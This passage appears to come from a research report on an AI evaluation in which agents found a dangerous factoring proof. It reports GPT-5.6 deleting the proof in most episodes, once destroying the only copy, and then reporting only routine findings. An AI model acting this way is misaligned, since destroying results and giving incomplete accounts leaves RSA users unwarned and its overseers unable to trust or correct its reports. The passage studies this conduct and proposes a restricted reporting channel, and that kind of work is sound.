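Under these conditions GPT-5.6 left the dangerous finding out of 93% of its reports. In 57% of the episodes it deleted the result and did not report it. In one, it destroyed the only copy of the factoring proof, read the routine files and then reported only the ordinary findings. In another report, however, it described the factoring result, explained the danger to RSA and recommended giving it the highest priority. Astra, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 rarely deleted the finding, and always reported the deletion when they did.

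The scenario is artificial in ways that probably encouraged deletion. The agent had no private channel and could not ask a person for advice, so it could either tell an organisation that leaked or tell nobody. The scenario also claimed that no human could repeat the discovery, which made secrecy look permanent, whereas in the real case two companies found weaknesses within months. The models may also have recognised that they were being tested, since reading a few lines of text that assert a historic proof is not much like doing weeks of research. The percentages are therefore weak evidence of how often a working research agent would hide a result.

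They do show that a model may withhold a finding from the people it works for without being told to, and that models from the same company can differ greatly. In the factoring case, if the agent silently deleted its result, everyone using RSA would be left without a warning, even though a replacement is available. The people running the agent could not correct its judgement either, because they could not tell its report from that of an agent that found nothing.

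Szilard's secret patent of the 1930s kept his idea from the public, but he gave it to the British government. An AI agent needs a similar way to report a dangerous result without making it public. A laboratory could give the agent a restricted channel to a few named people and tell it in advance that when it finds such a result, it should stop work, preserve the result and leave the details out of ordinary reports. Developers could then repeat the experiment with that channel available to see whether GPT-5.6 still deletes the proof.
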